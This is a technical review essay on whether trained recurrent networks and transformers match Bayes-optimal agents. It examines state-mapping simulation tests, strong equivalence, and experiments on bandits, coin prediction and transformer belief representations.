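A recurrent network with 64 numbers in its memory has a continuum of possible states, but up to 20 coin flips can take it to at most 2,097,151 of them. The map φ is defined only on those reachable states. Suppose a program stores the counts of heads and tails, plus a third number that stays zero whatever the inputs, and prints nonsense if the third number is anything else. Its reachable states map perfectly onto the counts. But an experimenter who pushes the internal state in some direction, as Mohammadpour and Franke did, may put it in a state that no sequence of inputs would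 produce, and the map doesn't predict what happens from there.

Finite episodes cause a different problem. Suppose a counting program for four-flip episodes saves a state by returning to its start state after two heads and two tails. Its prediction there, 1/2, is correct, and the episode ends before another flip could lead to a wrong prediction. The program makes the same predictions as the Bayesian agent throughout the episode, but its states don't map to the counts, because the start state would have to map to both (0,0) and (2,2). Another program could instead return to its state for one head and one tail. The two programs make the same predictions throughout the episode, but neither program's states map to the other's.

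Including the number of flips so far in every state fixes the proof, which then has to compare only histories of the same length. The counting program's state already includes this number as the sum of its counts. A network's state may not, in which case an experimenter would have to supply the number separately. Even then, the map is defined only up to the end of the episode.

The most serious limit in practice is that agreement is only approximate. The agent that considers only the 0.2 and 0.8 coins possible predicts heads with probability 0.800, to three decimals, both after 12 heads and after 11 heads and one tail. The two states differ only in how quickly the agent would change its mind. If eight tails follow, the correct predictions are 0.798 and 0.765, but on the 0.8 coin the chance of eight tails in a row is about 1 in 400,000. A network could therefore merge the two states while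 barely increasing its log loss, and there would then be no exact map from its states to the Bayesian agent's.

So near-perfect predictions don't guarantee a good map, and finding one shows something that the behavior alone doesn't. The quality of a map is also a matter of degree, which is why Mikulik and colleagues measure how large a learned map's errors are. However, a network that simply retains its whole history still allows an excellent map to the counts, as long as the map is flexible enough to compute them from that history.

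### Agents that act can forget more

An agent that has to predict every flip needs a memory that reflects even small changes in the posterior, while one that only has to choose needs a less detailed memory. One example is a two-armed bandit with uniform priors on both arms, episodes of three pulls and no discounting, where the agent picks its first arm at random.

Suppose arm A pays out on both of the first two pulls. The posterior is then Beta(3,1) for A and still Beta(1,1) for B, with predicted payoffs of 3/4 and 1/2. Or suppose B fails on the first pull and A pays out on the second. The posterior is then Beta(2,1) for A and Beta(1,2) for B, with predicted payoffs of 2/3 and 1/3. The beliefs about both arms differ, but with one pull left, the best action is to pull A in both cases, so an optimal agent can use one state for both. If it does, no function can map the agent's states to the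 full posterior, because it would have to map the merged state to two different posteriors. After two pulls, there are ten possible sets of counts, but an agent needs only two states ("pull A" and "pull B") to make the last decision optimally.

In this small bandit, an optimal agent can go much further. The table covers the histories that begin with arm A, and those that begin with arm B are mirror images.

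| History | Predicted payoff of A | Predicted payoff of B | Optimal next pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pays | 2/3 | 1/2 | A |
| A fails | 1/3 | 1/2 | B |
| A pays, A pays | 3/4 | 1/2 | A |
| A pays, A fails | 1/2 | 1/2 | either |
| A fails, B pays | 1/3 | 2/3 | B |
| A fails, B fails | 1/3 | 1/3 | either |

In the first two rows, two pulls remain, so the predicted payoffs alone don't determine the best choice, but the recursion for Q gives the answers shown. Every row is compatible with the rule of staying with an arm that has just paid out and leaving an arm that has just failed. An agent that follows this rule collects 5/3 on average, which is the most any agent can collect, so its behavior is exactly Bayes-optimal. Its input already includes which arm it pulled last and what happened, so it needs no memory and only a single state.

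The rule is no longer optimal with a fourth pull. If A pays out twice and then fails, its predicted payoff is 3/5, against 1/2 for the untried B, so the agent should stay with A, but following the rule would make it switch. An optimal agent must remember more in longer episodes, but near the end of any episode it can merge beliefs that differ only in ways that can't change a remaining decision.

In the coin game, optimal predictions guaranteed a map from the network's states to the Bayesian agent's (given a clock), and only the map back was in doubt. For bandits, the usual Bayesian agent, with its four counts, isn't minimal for choosing, so an optimal agent may merge some beliefs. In that case, the only map runs the other way, from the full posterior to the agent's states. If the agent also keeps apart histories that lead to the same counts, there is no map in either direction.

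Training a network to output its expected payoffs as well as its choice would restore some of the distinctions. The two posteriors with one pull left would then need different states, because their expected payoffs are 3/4 and 2/3. But Beta(1,1) and Beta(2,2) both have a mean of 1/2, so with one pull left, even correct expected payoffs for both arms don't determine the posterior.

In the rows marked "either", one optimal agent may pull A while another pulls B. In that case, neither agent simulates the other, because simulation requires equal outputs. For this reason, Mikulik and colleagues compare their bandit agents' behavior by reward rather than action by action.

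### How each update gets done

Even if an experimenter found exact maps in both directions between a network and a Bayesian agent, the maps would not show how the network gets from one state to the next. The definition treats each update as a single step, however much computation it involves.

Two different programs could implement the agent with two possible coins. The first stores the posterior probabilities of the two coins. After each flip, it multiplies them by 0.8 and 0.2, or by 0.2 and 0.8, depending on the result, and rescales them to add up to 1. The second stores a single whole number, d, adds 1 for heads and subtracts 1 for tails, and converts d into a prediction by a fixed formula. Each value of d corresponds to exactly one pair of probabilities, so each program's states can be mapped to the other's. The programs are therefore computationally equivalent in the sense of Mikulik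 and colleagues, even though only the first carries out Bayes' rule step by step.

Cognitive scientists describe this gap as the difference between *weak* and *strong equivalence*. Two procedures are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. Buller's definition of strong equivalence, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, also requires that every intermediate state of one procedure has exactly one counterpart in the other, and that the transitions between these states match. This is nearly the same as two-way simulation, applied to the steps within an update instead of to whole updates.

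Buller discusses a computer that returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126 for the inputs 1 to 6. It might calculate (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)(n−5) and add n, or it might add 2n − n to the same product. The philosopher Owen Flanagan suggested accepting both as explanations of the computer's behavior. Buller objects that they make incompatible claims about the computer's intermediate states, and that at most one of those claims is true. That seems right if the aim is to explain how the computer gets its answer, but the difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict the answer.

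Ridge regression is a case closer to real networks. To make predictions, an agent can keep two running sums over the examples, XᵀX and Xᵀy, and forget the examples. It then has to estimate the weights from these sums. One program solves for the weights directly. Another uses gradient descent, which starts from zero and takes small steps that reduce the error, and stops when the estimate no longer changes at the precision of its output. Between examples, both programs store the same sums. Because their states and outputs match, the identity map is a simulation in both directions.

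In the earlier one-weight example, with a noise variance of 0.25, x = 1 and y = 0.5, the direct program divides 0.5 by 1.25 and gets 0.4. With a step size of 0.4, the gradient program approaches 0.4 through 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375. Anyone who looks only at the states between examples will miss these intermediate values.

Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, proposes telling such procedures apart by how the number of steps varies with the input. The total number means little, since it depends on the machine and on what counts as a step. A chain of operations that always has the same length could count as one operation on a more powerful machine, but a loop whose number of rounds depends on the input could not. In the regression example, with the step size reduced to 0.1, the gradient program takes 35 steps to get within 1% of the answer for an example at x = 1, and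 9 for an example at x = 2. The direct program does one division in both cases.

Psychologists use reaction times this way. Buller describes an experiment by Saul Sternberg, who showed people a list of one to six digits and then asked whether a certain digit had been on it. People took longer to answer when the list was longer, but the digit's position made no difference. This suggests that people search the whole list even after they have found the digit, which we couldn't tell from their answers alone.

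Reaction times are less useful for neural networks, because a network with a fixed number of layers does about the same amount of computation for every input. If it ran gradient descent through its layers, it would take a fixed number of steps, and its estimates would be wrong in cases that converge slowly. Nine steps of size 0.1 would leave the estimate for x = 1 about 30% short. An experimenter could then distinguish the network from the direct program by its outputs. If the outputs are the same, the evidence has to come from the intermediate values in the layers.

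Pylyshyn regards matching step counts as necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence, and offers no complete test for which operations count as basic. Comparing a network's procedure with the Bayesian agent's raises a further problem, because Bayes' rule determines which posterior follows from which data but not how to compute it. Multiplying and rescaling probabilities, adding one to a count, and correcting a running prediction are all ways of applying the rule where they give the right answers. The claim that a network uses the Bayesian agent's algorithm therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies which of these algorithms the Bayesian agent uses.

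## What did the simulation experiments on recurrent agents find?

In 2020, Mikulik and colleagues looked for maps between the states of trained recurrent networks and those of Bayesian agents. Kuo and colleagues repeated the search in 2025 on a wider range of tasks. Both groups found that a network's states usually map well onto the Bayesian agent's, but the reverse map is less reliable.

### Fourteen small tasks

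In all 14 of the 2020 tasks, an episode lasts 20 steps. In ten of them, the network predicts the next observation, which may be a coin flip, the roll of a three-sided die, a waiting time or a number from a normal distribution. In the other four, it plays a two-armed bandit, with payoffs that are 0 or 1 in two tasks and normally distributed in the other two. Mikulik and colleagues trained ten LSTM networks per task, each from different random weights. They used 32 units per layer for the prediction tasks and 256 for the bandits. Three would in principle be enough for the prediction tasks, but the smallest networks took longer to train.

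The experiments compared predictions by giving the network and the Bayesian agent the same observations and adding up the KL divergences between their predictions over the episode. For the coin with a uniform prior, the median total fell from 3.18 nats before training to 0.006 after. An agent that always predicted 1/2 would total 2.72 nats. On the other prediction tasks, the trained networks' totals ranged from 0.001 to 0.066 nats.

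On the bandit tasks, the trained networks came within 0.002 to 0.010 of the reference agent's reward, compared with 0.083 to 0.415 for untrained networks. These gaps appear to be averages per pull, although the paper's formula adds up rewards over whole episodes. On the bandit with uniform priors, trying each arm three times and then sticking with the better one earns 1.75 more per 20-pull episode than pulling at random, so an untrained network's gap of 0.109 can't be an episode total.

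The ten networks for each task behaved differently early in training and then converged on the Bayesian agent's behavior. The match also held in 30-step episodes, a length not used in training. Mikulik and colleagues describe the Bayes-optimal policy as a fixed point of training. In their experiments, training reliably reached this policy when the network had enough memory. Networks without recurrence, which received only the last few observations, did much worse.

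### An approximate reference for the bandits

The reference agent for the bandits follows the Gittins index, which isn't exactly optimal over a fixed number of pulls, as Lattimore notes in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015). Mikulik and colleagues cite an unrelated paper for their method of calculating the index. They probably meant to cite Edwards's *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* (2019), which covers the same two kinds of payoff and assumes an unlimited number of pulls.

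With their discount of 0.95 per pull, 36% of the weight in an endless game falls after pull 20. The index therefore includes the value of information that could only help on pulls that never happen. In the earlier example of arm A with 10 payouts in 19 pulls and an untried arm B, A is the better choice for the last pull, but B has the higher index. Following the index there lowers the expected payout by 11/21 − 1/2, or about 0.02.

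An exact reference was easy to compute for the bandits with payoffs of 0 or 1, because only 8,855 sets of counts can occur before the last pull and a computer can work backward through all of them. A survey, *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), reports a running time of about 4 milliseconds for 60 pulls. It also describes a very similar calculation from 1964, with a cutoff at 25 pulls and the same discount of 0.95.

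The approximation probably matters little here. A network trained on 20-pull episodes could earn more than the reference agent, and the reported gaps would not show this because they are absolute values. But the approximation affects only the comparison of outputs, since the Bayesian agent's state consists of the same four counts under either rule.

### The approximate simulation test

An exact simulation would require checking every possible input sequence. Mikulik and colleagues instead sampled sequences and measured how far a learned map falls short:

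1. Give both agents the same inputs. In the bandits, the trained network chooses the arms, and the Bayesian agent receives the same record of pulls and payoffs.
2. Record both agents' states throughout 500 episodes.
3. Find the directions in which the network's states vary most (its *principal components*), and keep only as many as the Bayesian state has numbers. That means two for a coin and four for a bandit. Rescale each to a variance of 1.
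4. Train a small neural network, the map, to convert one agent's states into the other's.
5. On 500 new episodes, calculate the mean squared error of the converted states. This is the *state dissimilarity*. A map that always gave the average state would score about 1.
6. Put each converted state into the receiving agent and compare its output with that of the agent the state came from. The difference is the *output dissimilarity*.
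7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 in the other direction.

When the Bayesian agent's states go into the network in step 6, the map supplies only part of the state the network needs. The coin network needs 64 numbers, but the map supplies only two components. Mikulik and colleagues set the other components to their average values. Those components account for 3% to 12% of the variance in the trained networks' states, depending on the task.

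Here are the median results for six of the tasks, with the untrained network's value before the slash and the trained network's after it:

| Task | States, network to Bayes | Outputs, network to Bayes | States, Bayes to network | Outputs, Bayes to network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, Beta(1,1) | 0.343 / 0.031 | 0.162 / 0.0006 | 0.209 / 0.015 | 0.152 / 0.030 |
| Coin, Beta(1,5) | 0.445 / 0.023 | 0.419 / 0.0002 | 0.326 / 0.010 | 0.289 / 0.156 |
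| Three-sided die, uniform prior | 0.091 / 0.014 | 0.194 / 0.001 | 0.085 / 0.005 | 0.176 / 0.010 |
| Normal numbers, low noise | 0.214 / 0.011 | 4.57 / 0.013 | 0.015 / 0.006 | 1.28 / 0.746 |
| Bandit, uniform priors | 0.036 / 0.023 | 0.114 / 0.002 | 0.061 / 0.021 | 0.045 / 0.104 |
| Bandit, normal payoffs, wide prior | 0.061 / 0.038 | 0.419 / 0.011 | 0.052 / 0.018 | 0.438 / 0.430 |

The output figures for the prediction tasks appear to be in nats per step, because the untrained values are about a twentieth of the whole-episode totals.

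After training, the map from the network to the Bayesian agent works well on all six tasks. The reverse map also matches the states, but the outputs often differ. For the Beta(1,1) coin, the trained network normally differs from the Bayesian agent by 0.0003 nats per flip. When its memory state is replaced with one converted from the Bayesian agent, the difference rises to 0.030, a hundred times as much. For the Beta(1,5) coin, the error rises to about half that of an untrained network. In both bandits in the table, a trained network with converted states earns about as little as an untrained one. The loss is only 0.008 per pull in a third bandit, where the priors favor one arm from the start.

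### Why the map back fails

Mikulik and colleagues attribute the failure to non-minimal memory. If the network, like the list program, has different states for heads-tails and tails-heads, the map from the counts can return only one state for both. Because the map minimizes squared error, it returns roughly the average of the two. The network might not reach that average state after any sequence of flips, and its output there could be wrong.

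This is plausible, but their measurements don't establish it. If the components that the map supplies differed much between heads-tails and tails-heads, the state dissimilarity from Bayes to network would be high. For the Beta(1,1) coin, it is only 0.015, lower than in the direction that works. The bad outputs therefore probably come from the components that the experimenters set to their averages. Those components might encode the order of the flips, as Mikulik and colleagues suspect. But they might also contain more detail about the counts, in which case a map that supplied all 64 numbers could succeed.

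As a control, the experimenters could keep the leading components at their true values and set only the others to their averages. If the outputs still went wrong, the averaging alone would be enough to explain the failure.

### Untrained networks do well on part of the test

On the bandit tasks, state dissimilarity from the network to the Bayesian agent is low even before training. Training reduces it from 0.036 to 0.023 when the priors are uniform, but raises it slightly, from 0.028 to 0.040, when the priors favor one arm.

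Mikulik and colleagues suspect a *reservoir effect*. A large recurrent network with random weights mixes each new input into its state, so different histories usually lead to different states. The network retains the history without having learned anything, and the map can do the counting, as with the list program. Low state dissimilarity in this direction shows only that the network has retained the necessary information.

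Output dissimilarity from network to Bayes separates trained from untrained networks, but it largely repeats the behavioral comparison. If the map recovers the counts, the Bayesian agent produces its usual output from them, so the test compares the usual outputs of the Bayesian agent and the network. For untrained networks in the four bandits, the dissimilarity is 0.114, 0.150, 0.419 and 0.085, close to the plain reward gaps of 0.109, 0.151, 0.415 and 0.083.

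One result goes beyond behavior. For the Beta(1,1) coin, state dissimilarity from network to Bayes fell with training from 0.343 to 0.031, even though the map used only the two leading components. The counts therefore account for most of the variation in the trained network's memory. The measure fell on all ten prediction tasks, by factors of about 2 to 19. This is good evidence that training to predict organizes memory around the Bayesian statistics, though the bandit tasks show little sign of it.

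### Do the networks "implement" Bayesian agents?

The title of the 2020 paper says that meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents. If "implement" requires only a map from the network's states to the Bayesian agent's, as in Milner's work, the results support that claim to a good approximation. But the claim is then weak, because near-optimal behavior and a memory of the history are almost enough to make it true.

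Mikulik and colleagues make stronger claims elsewhere in the paper. They conclude that the experiments confirm fully trained networks and Bayes-optimal agents are "computationally equivalent". By the paper's own definition, equivalence requires maps in both directions, but the discussion section says that the networks do not always simulate the Bayesian agents. It would be more accurate to say that the networks behave like Bayes-optimal agents and retain the information those agents use. One version of the abstract says that memory-based meta-learning "might serve as" a general technique for approximating Bayes-optimal agents, while the conference version says that it "is" one. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because the experiments covered fourteen tasks with known solutions.

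### Training agents to predict

Kuo and colleagues asked whether training a network to predict would give it states closer to Bayesian beliefs. Their standard agent is a recurrent network with 256 units, followed by a narrow *bottleneck* layer of 4 to 16 numbers and then a layer that chooses actions. They train the whole network only on reward.

The predictive agent has the same layers, plus two modules that use the bottleneck to predict the next observation and reward. The prediction errors train the recurrent network and the bottleneck, while reward trains only the part that chooses actions. The bottleneck holds the mean and variance of a distribution over a hidden variable, and a KL term penalizes changes to that distribution beyond what the predictions require.

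They compared the agents on six classes of task:

- **Two-armed bandit.** The payoffs are 0 or 1, and episodes last 40 pulls.
- **Dynamic bandit.** Each arm switches at random between two payoff probabilities, so old evidence goes out of date.
- **Stationary Tiger.** One of two doors hides a tiger, which costs 100, and the other hides a treasure worth 10. The agent can pay 1 to listen for the tiger, and what it hears is right 70% or 80% of the time.
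- **Dynamic Tiger.** The tiger also changes doors with probability 0.1 at each step.
- **Oracle bandit.** One of 11 arms pays little but reveals which other arm pays best.
- **Latent goal cart.** The agent steers a cart toward a hidden goal at +1 or −1, using noisy information about its distance from the goal.

Kuo and colleagues made two main changes to the simulation test. The Bayes-optimal agent now generated the histories, and they examined both the recurrent layer and the bottleneck. Both agents approached the optimal reward on every task except the oracle bandit and the hardest dynamic Tiger, where only the predictive agent did. These are some of the mean state dissimilarities after training, multiplied by 100, with the standard agent before the slash and the predictive agent after it:

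| Task | Bottleneck, network to Bayes | Bottleneck, Bayes to network | Recurrent layer, Bayes to network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 5.41 / 1.77 | 5.38 / 0.81 | 11.4 / 21.4 |
| Dynamic bandit, different payoffs per arm | 0.34 / 0.93 | 3.49 / 1.45 | 10.5 / 4.9 |
| Stationary Tiger, 80% accuracy | 0.08 / 0.31 | 8.04 / 2.92 | 25.0 / 28.3 |
| Dynamic Tiger, 80% accuracy | 0.04 / 0.10 | 6.27 / 1.78 | 29.5 / 14.4 |
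| Oracle bandit | 6.45 / 0.08 | 51.3 / 2.33 | 53.7 / 39.3 |
| Latent goal cart | 2.35 / 0.24 | 30.5 / 13.2 | 36.0 / 32.8 |

The predictive agent's advantage is mainly in the middle column. On the dynamic bandit and both Tiger tasks, the map recovers the Bayesian belief from the standard agent's bottleneck at least as accurately as from the predictive agent's. But the standard agent's bottleneck also varies in ways that the belief doesn't determine. So on these tasks, training to predict removed surplus content from the bottleneck rather than adding information about the belief. The recurrent layer retains a lot of surplus content in both agents. On the two-armed bandit and the stationary Tiger, the predictive agent's recurrent layer is further from the Bayesian states than the standard agent's.

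The errors in the middle column may be misleading because they depend on how widely the network's states vary. Mikulik and colleagues rescaled the states, but Kuo and colleagues don't mention doing so when they describe their test. Without rescaling, a bottleneck with smaller values would get a lower error even if the map explained the same share of its variation. The KL penalty may well affect the size of those values.

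Kuo and colleagues' results also bear on why the map from Bayes back to the network failed in 2020. Mikulik and colleagues found small state errors and large output errors in that direction. In Kuo and colleagues' standard agents, the recurrent layer often shows large state errors and small output errors. On the dynamic bandit in the table, the states match poorly, but the output dissimilarity is 0.0103 from Bayes to network and 0.0101 from network to Bayes. Kuo and colleagues describe their map as producing the network's whole state, whereas the 2020 map produced a few components and set the others to their averages. This fits the suspicion that using averages caused much of the 2020 failure. The results also suggest that the standard agent's choices depend little on its surplus memory. However, the comparison isn't conclusive because the two studies used different recurrent networks and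 tasks.

Few others seem to have used this type of test since 2020. Several groups have decoded beliefs from recurrent states, but decoding only tests whether the network's states can be mapped to Bayesian beliefs, and an untrained network can pass that test.

### The oracle bandit

In the oracle bandit, one of the first ten arms pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh arm, the oracle, pays a tenth of the best arm's number, so a payoff of 0.3 means that arm 3 is the best. Each episode has six pulls. An agent that pulls the oracle first and then the best arm five times collects 25.55 on average, compared with 14.4 for an agent that searches the ten arms without the oracle.

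The standard agent learned to pull the oracle first but did not use the answer consistently. Kuo and colleagues attribute this to its inadequate representation, which fits their measurements. But the agent's failure to use the answer could also have caused the inadequate representation. Reward alone does little to train the network to remember the oracle's payoff until the policy uses it, and the policy can't use it until the network remembers it. Training the network to predict can solve this problem, because the oracle's payoff helps predict the other arms' payoffs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the predictive signal helps agents learn this task, but weaker evidence that a poor match to Bayesian states caused the standard agent's failure.

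Kuo and colleagues also trained modified versions of the predictive agent. Removing the KL penalty greatly worsened the match on the oracle bandit, where the output dissimilarity from Bayes to network rose from 0.03 to 0.59. The effect on other tasks was mixed. In the cart task, for example, the state dissimilarity from Bayes to network fell from 0.132 to 0.032. Training the recurrent network on reward as well as prediction brought no consistent improvement. This supports their view that most of the benefit comes from learning to predict, though the KL penalty can also be important, as it was on the oracle bandit.

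On the oracle bandit, the agent earned little reward and its states matched beliefs poorly when the bottleneck had only one or two numbers. The match was close with anything from a few numbers up to 32, so a narrow bottleneck is not what makes the states resemble beliefs.

### Does a closer match improve transfer?

Kuo and colleagues trained both agents on the dynamic Tiger with 70% accuracy and then tested them at 80% without further training. The predictive agent's average return was −15.94 and the standard agent's was −25.56. In another experiment, the best arm in the oracle bandit was always among arms 1 to 5 during initial training and among arms 6 to 10 afterward. The predictive agent learned the new version faster. Kuo and colleagues suggest that the predictive agent generalized better because it had better representations.

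The experiments don't distinguish this explanation from a simpler one, that the standard agent may have done worse after the change because it was already worse before it. The two tasks used for initial training, the dynamic Tiger at 70% and the oracle bandit, are the same kinds on which the standard agent had failed to reach the optimal reward. In the oracle experiment, the predictive agent presumably also kept learning from its predictions during the second phase, which could speed up learning regardless of how well its states matched Bayesian beliefs.

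A perfect match on the original task would not guarantee good transfer either. Suppose the agent listens twice and hears the tiger behind the left door both times. Allowing for the tiger's movements, the probability that it is there is 0.82 at the original 70% accuracy and 0.92 at the new task's 80%. The agent gets no signal that its hearing has improved, so even if its beliefs were exactly right for the original task, it would keep estimating 0.82. It would be too cautious in the new task, though this may not reduce its reward much, since the penalty for opening the wrong door is 100.

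A better experiment would start with agents that earn the same reward on the original task but differ in how closely their states match Bayesian beliefs. If the agents with closer matches transferred better, and differences in training signal did not explain the result, the case for a causal link between Bayesian-like states and transfer would be much stronger. The modified agents could have provided part of this comparison, but Kuo and colleagues report transfer results only for the standard and predictive agents.

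## Can the comparison be made for transformers?

Mikulik et al. and Kuo et al. ran their simulation tests on recurrent networks, whose internal state is easy to identify. A transformer has two candidates for its state, and neither fits well.

The first is the full store of keys and values. It is a state in the strict sense, but it grows with every flip, like the list program's state.

The second candidate is the *activation* at the last position, the list of numbers that the network computes for the newest token and turns into a prediction. Most studies use it, and its fixed length makes it easier to compare with a posterior. However, the top layer's activation isn't a memory, because the network processes later tokens using keys and values computed earlier in the network, never the top layer's output. If an experimenter altered that output after the third flip, only the prediction for the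 fourth flip would change.

### Different prompts, different activations

The Bayesian agent has the same state after heads-tails as after tails-heads. A transformer almost surely does not, according to a theorem by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*. If the initial weights are random and training consists of any finite number of gradient descent steps, then with probability 1 any two different prompts produce different final activations at the last position. Mathematicians call such a function *injective*. The proof goes roughly like this:

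1. Take two prompts and let D(w) be the squared distance between their activations when the network has weights w. All the network's components are real-analytic functions, which means that a power series describes them near every point. D is therefore real-analytic too.
2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, just as a curve in a plane has no area.
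3. To rule out the first case, it is enough to find one choice of weights that separates the prompts. If the last tokens differ, the network can simply copy the last token into its activation. If the difference comes earlier, one attention head can look at the place where it occurs.
4. Random initial weights therefore have no chance of giving the two prompts the same activation. A gradient step can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it can't squash a region with volume into a set without any, apart from exceptions that themselves have measure zero. The chance therefore remains zero after training.
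5. There are only finitely many prompts up to the maximum length, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

The theorem assumes exact real-number arithmetic and smooth activation functions. It covers plain and mini-batch gradient descent, but most developers train transformers with adaptive methods such as Adam. Someone could also build a counterexample by hand, such as by giving two tokens identical embeddings.

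Experiments on real models partly fill these gaps. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no two with the same activation in any layer. In the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, far above the collision threshold of 0.000001. But the prompts were ordinary text and code. Lists of coin flips that differ only in order would be a harder test, because training favors similar activations for them.

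### Why an exact test fails

Ten heads and ten tails can occur in 184,756 different orders. The Bayesian agent is in the same state after all of them, but the transformer almost surely has a different activation for each. As with the list program, no function can map the counts exactly to these activations, so exact two-way simulation fails however well the transformer has learned the task.

In the other direction, from activations to counts, a map that respects transitions always exists, because the activation determines the flips and the flips determine the counts. This is true even of a transformer with random weights. An exact comparison of states therefore gives the same result for a Bayesian transformer as for an arbitrary one. Only the condition on outputs separates them, and an experimenter can check outputs without looking inside.

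The map may also be extremely irregular. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that recovers a prompt by trying possible tokens at each position until the activation matches. It recovered 20-token prompts perfectly from GPT-2 Small, but it needs the activations at every position. They did not provide an efficient method that uses only the last activation, and left that to future work.

A useful test therefore has to limit the map and measure how well it does. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) used flexible maps to perfectly align randomly initialized language models with an algorithm for a task those models could not perform. Most researchers use linear maps, as neuroscientists often do with brain recordings. Critics have called linear maps both too permissive and too restrictive, according to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational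 Explanation* (2025).

Even a linear map is too permissive for the coin task. Attention weights in an untrained transformer are usually close to equal, so an attention layer outputs roughly the average of its vectors for the flips so far. That average is a linear function of the share of heads, so a linear map could recover the Bayesian agent's counts at any given position without the network having been trained. A good test needs a task in which the belief is a more complicated function of the history.

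### A fractal in the activations

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, gave the first demonstration that a transformer's activations contain beliefs of this more complicated kind in linear form. They used a hidden Markov model called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. In one version, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.15. It then emits the new state's own letter with probability 0.6 and each of the other letters with probability 0.2. An observer who knows these numbers but sees only the letters has the following beliefs:

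| Letters so far | State 1 (favors A) | State 2 (favors B) | State 3 (favors C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A, A | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| A, B | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| B, A | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

The order of the letters matters here because the hidden state can change between them. The three probabilities add up to 1, so each belief is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs after all possible sequences form a fractal. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) notes that these beliefs are the states of the minimal predictor unless the description of the process contains redundancy. They therefore serve the same purpose as the counts for the coin.

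Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next letter, then used linear regression to predict the observer's three probabilities from the 64 numbers in the final activation. The predicted points reproduced the fractal in detail. This is a more demanding match than the curve in the wind-tunnel study, which ordered activations only by entropy.

Three controls support the result. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so the linear map distinguishes trained from untrained networks. The fractal also appeared when the researchers fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every activation to the middle of the triangle.

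But in Mess3, the observer's belief is a linear function of the probabilities for the next letter, so a network that represented only those probabilities could show the same fractal. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. An observer who knows where each group of three starts considers 0 and 1 equally likely for the next bit at the start of a group, after a first bit of 0, and after a first bit of 1. The observer's belief is different in each of these cases, and the difference matters for predicting the third bit.

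An observer of this process can hold 36 distinct beliefs. The regression recovered them from the activations of all layers together, but not from the final activation alone. Distances between the recovered points matched distances between the true beliefs well (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-bit predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). This comparison probably favors beliefs somewhat, because the regression was fitted to them, but it still shows that the activations contain more information than the next-bit prediction.

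Both experiments map the transformer's activations to an observer's beliefs, so they test states but not transitions. The beliefs recovered at successive positions follow Bayes' rule, but the network does not necessarily compute each belief from the previous one.

### Updating without a previous belief

Bayes' rule is recursive, since each new belief depends on the previous one. Attention instead reads all the earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, studied how a one-layer transformer deals with this in Mess3. They found that attention computes something close to

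P(state now) + Σ_s [ P(state now | token s) − P(state now) ].

Each earlier token adds a correction, computed as if that token were the only evidence. In the version of Mess3 above, a new A adds 0.267 to the probability of state 1, and this correction is multiplied by 0.55 at every further step. After two As, the formula gives 0.75, close to the correct 0.73. After a long run of As, it gives 0.93 instead of 0.82, because it doesn't account for overlap in the evidence from different tokens. The feedforward layer that follows attention converts these sums into nearly the right beliefs.

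The theory makes predictions that could easily have failed. If x is the probability of moving to a particular other state, attention to earlier tokens should be multiplied by 1 − 3x with each step back, whatever the tokens are, and it was. If x is above 1/3, this factor is negative, so the corrections should alternate in sign. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head should not be enough. Networks with one head did predict worse, and they represented the beliefs incompletely. In networks with two heads, one head supplied the positive corrections and the other supplied the negative ones.

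The match was best for processes whose letters give moderate information about the state. Piotrowski and colleagues do not explain exactly how the feedforward layer contributes. Their study tests the network's internal states at two points within one update, and the procedure that connects them. It is strong evidence that the network computes a new belief from the tokens at each position instead of carrying one forward, even though successive beliefs are related almost as Bayes' rule requires.

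### Changing the weights on tasks

In Mess3, the unknown is a state that keeps changing. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, returned to unknowns that stay fixed for a whole episode. In their simplest task, each sequence consists of rolls of one of three biased dice. For each die, they averaged the activations late in its sequences and subtracted the average over all dice. They call the result the die's *task vector*. They then described each activation as

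overall average + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + β₃θ₃ + a vector for the latest roll,

where θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ are the task vectors, and the weights β are non-negative and add up to 1. As rolls came in, the weights closely followed the exact posterior probabilities of the three dice. The same was true of three linear regression tasks and three Markov chains. The description fitted well in most layers but broke down in late ones, where it explained only 52% to 60% of the variance for Markov chains.

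To test whether the network uses these weights, Yan and colleagues also replaced them with random ones and compared the network's output with the mixture of task predictions that the new weights imply. For dice, the KL divergence from this mixture fell from 0.11 without the replacement to 0.03 with it, and for Markov chains from 0.23 to 0.06. When they assigned the task vectors to the wrong chains, the divergence stayed between 0.14 and 0.20. The study therefore tests states and, by intervention, outputs, but not transitions, because the experimenters set the weights at every position. To test transitions, they could have changed the weights at only one position and checked whether the network updated the altered posterior correctly after the next roll.

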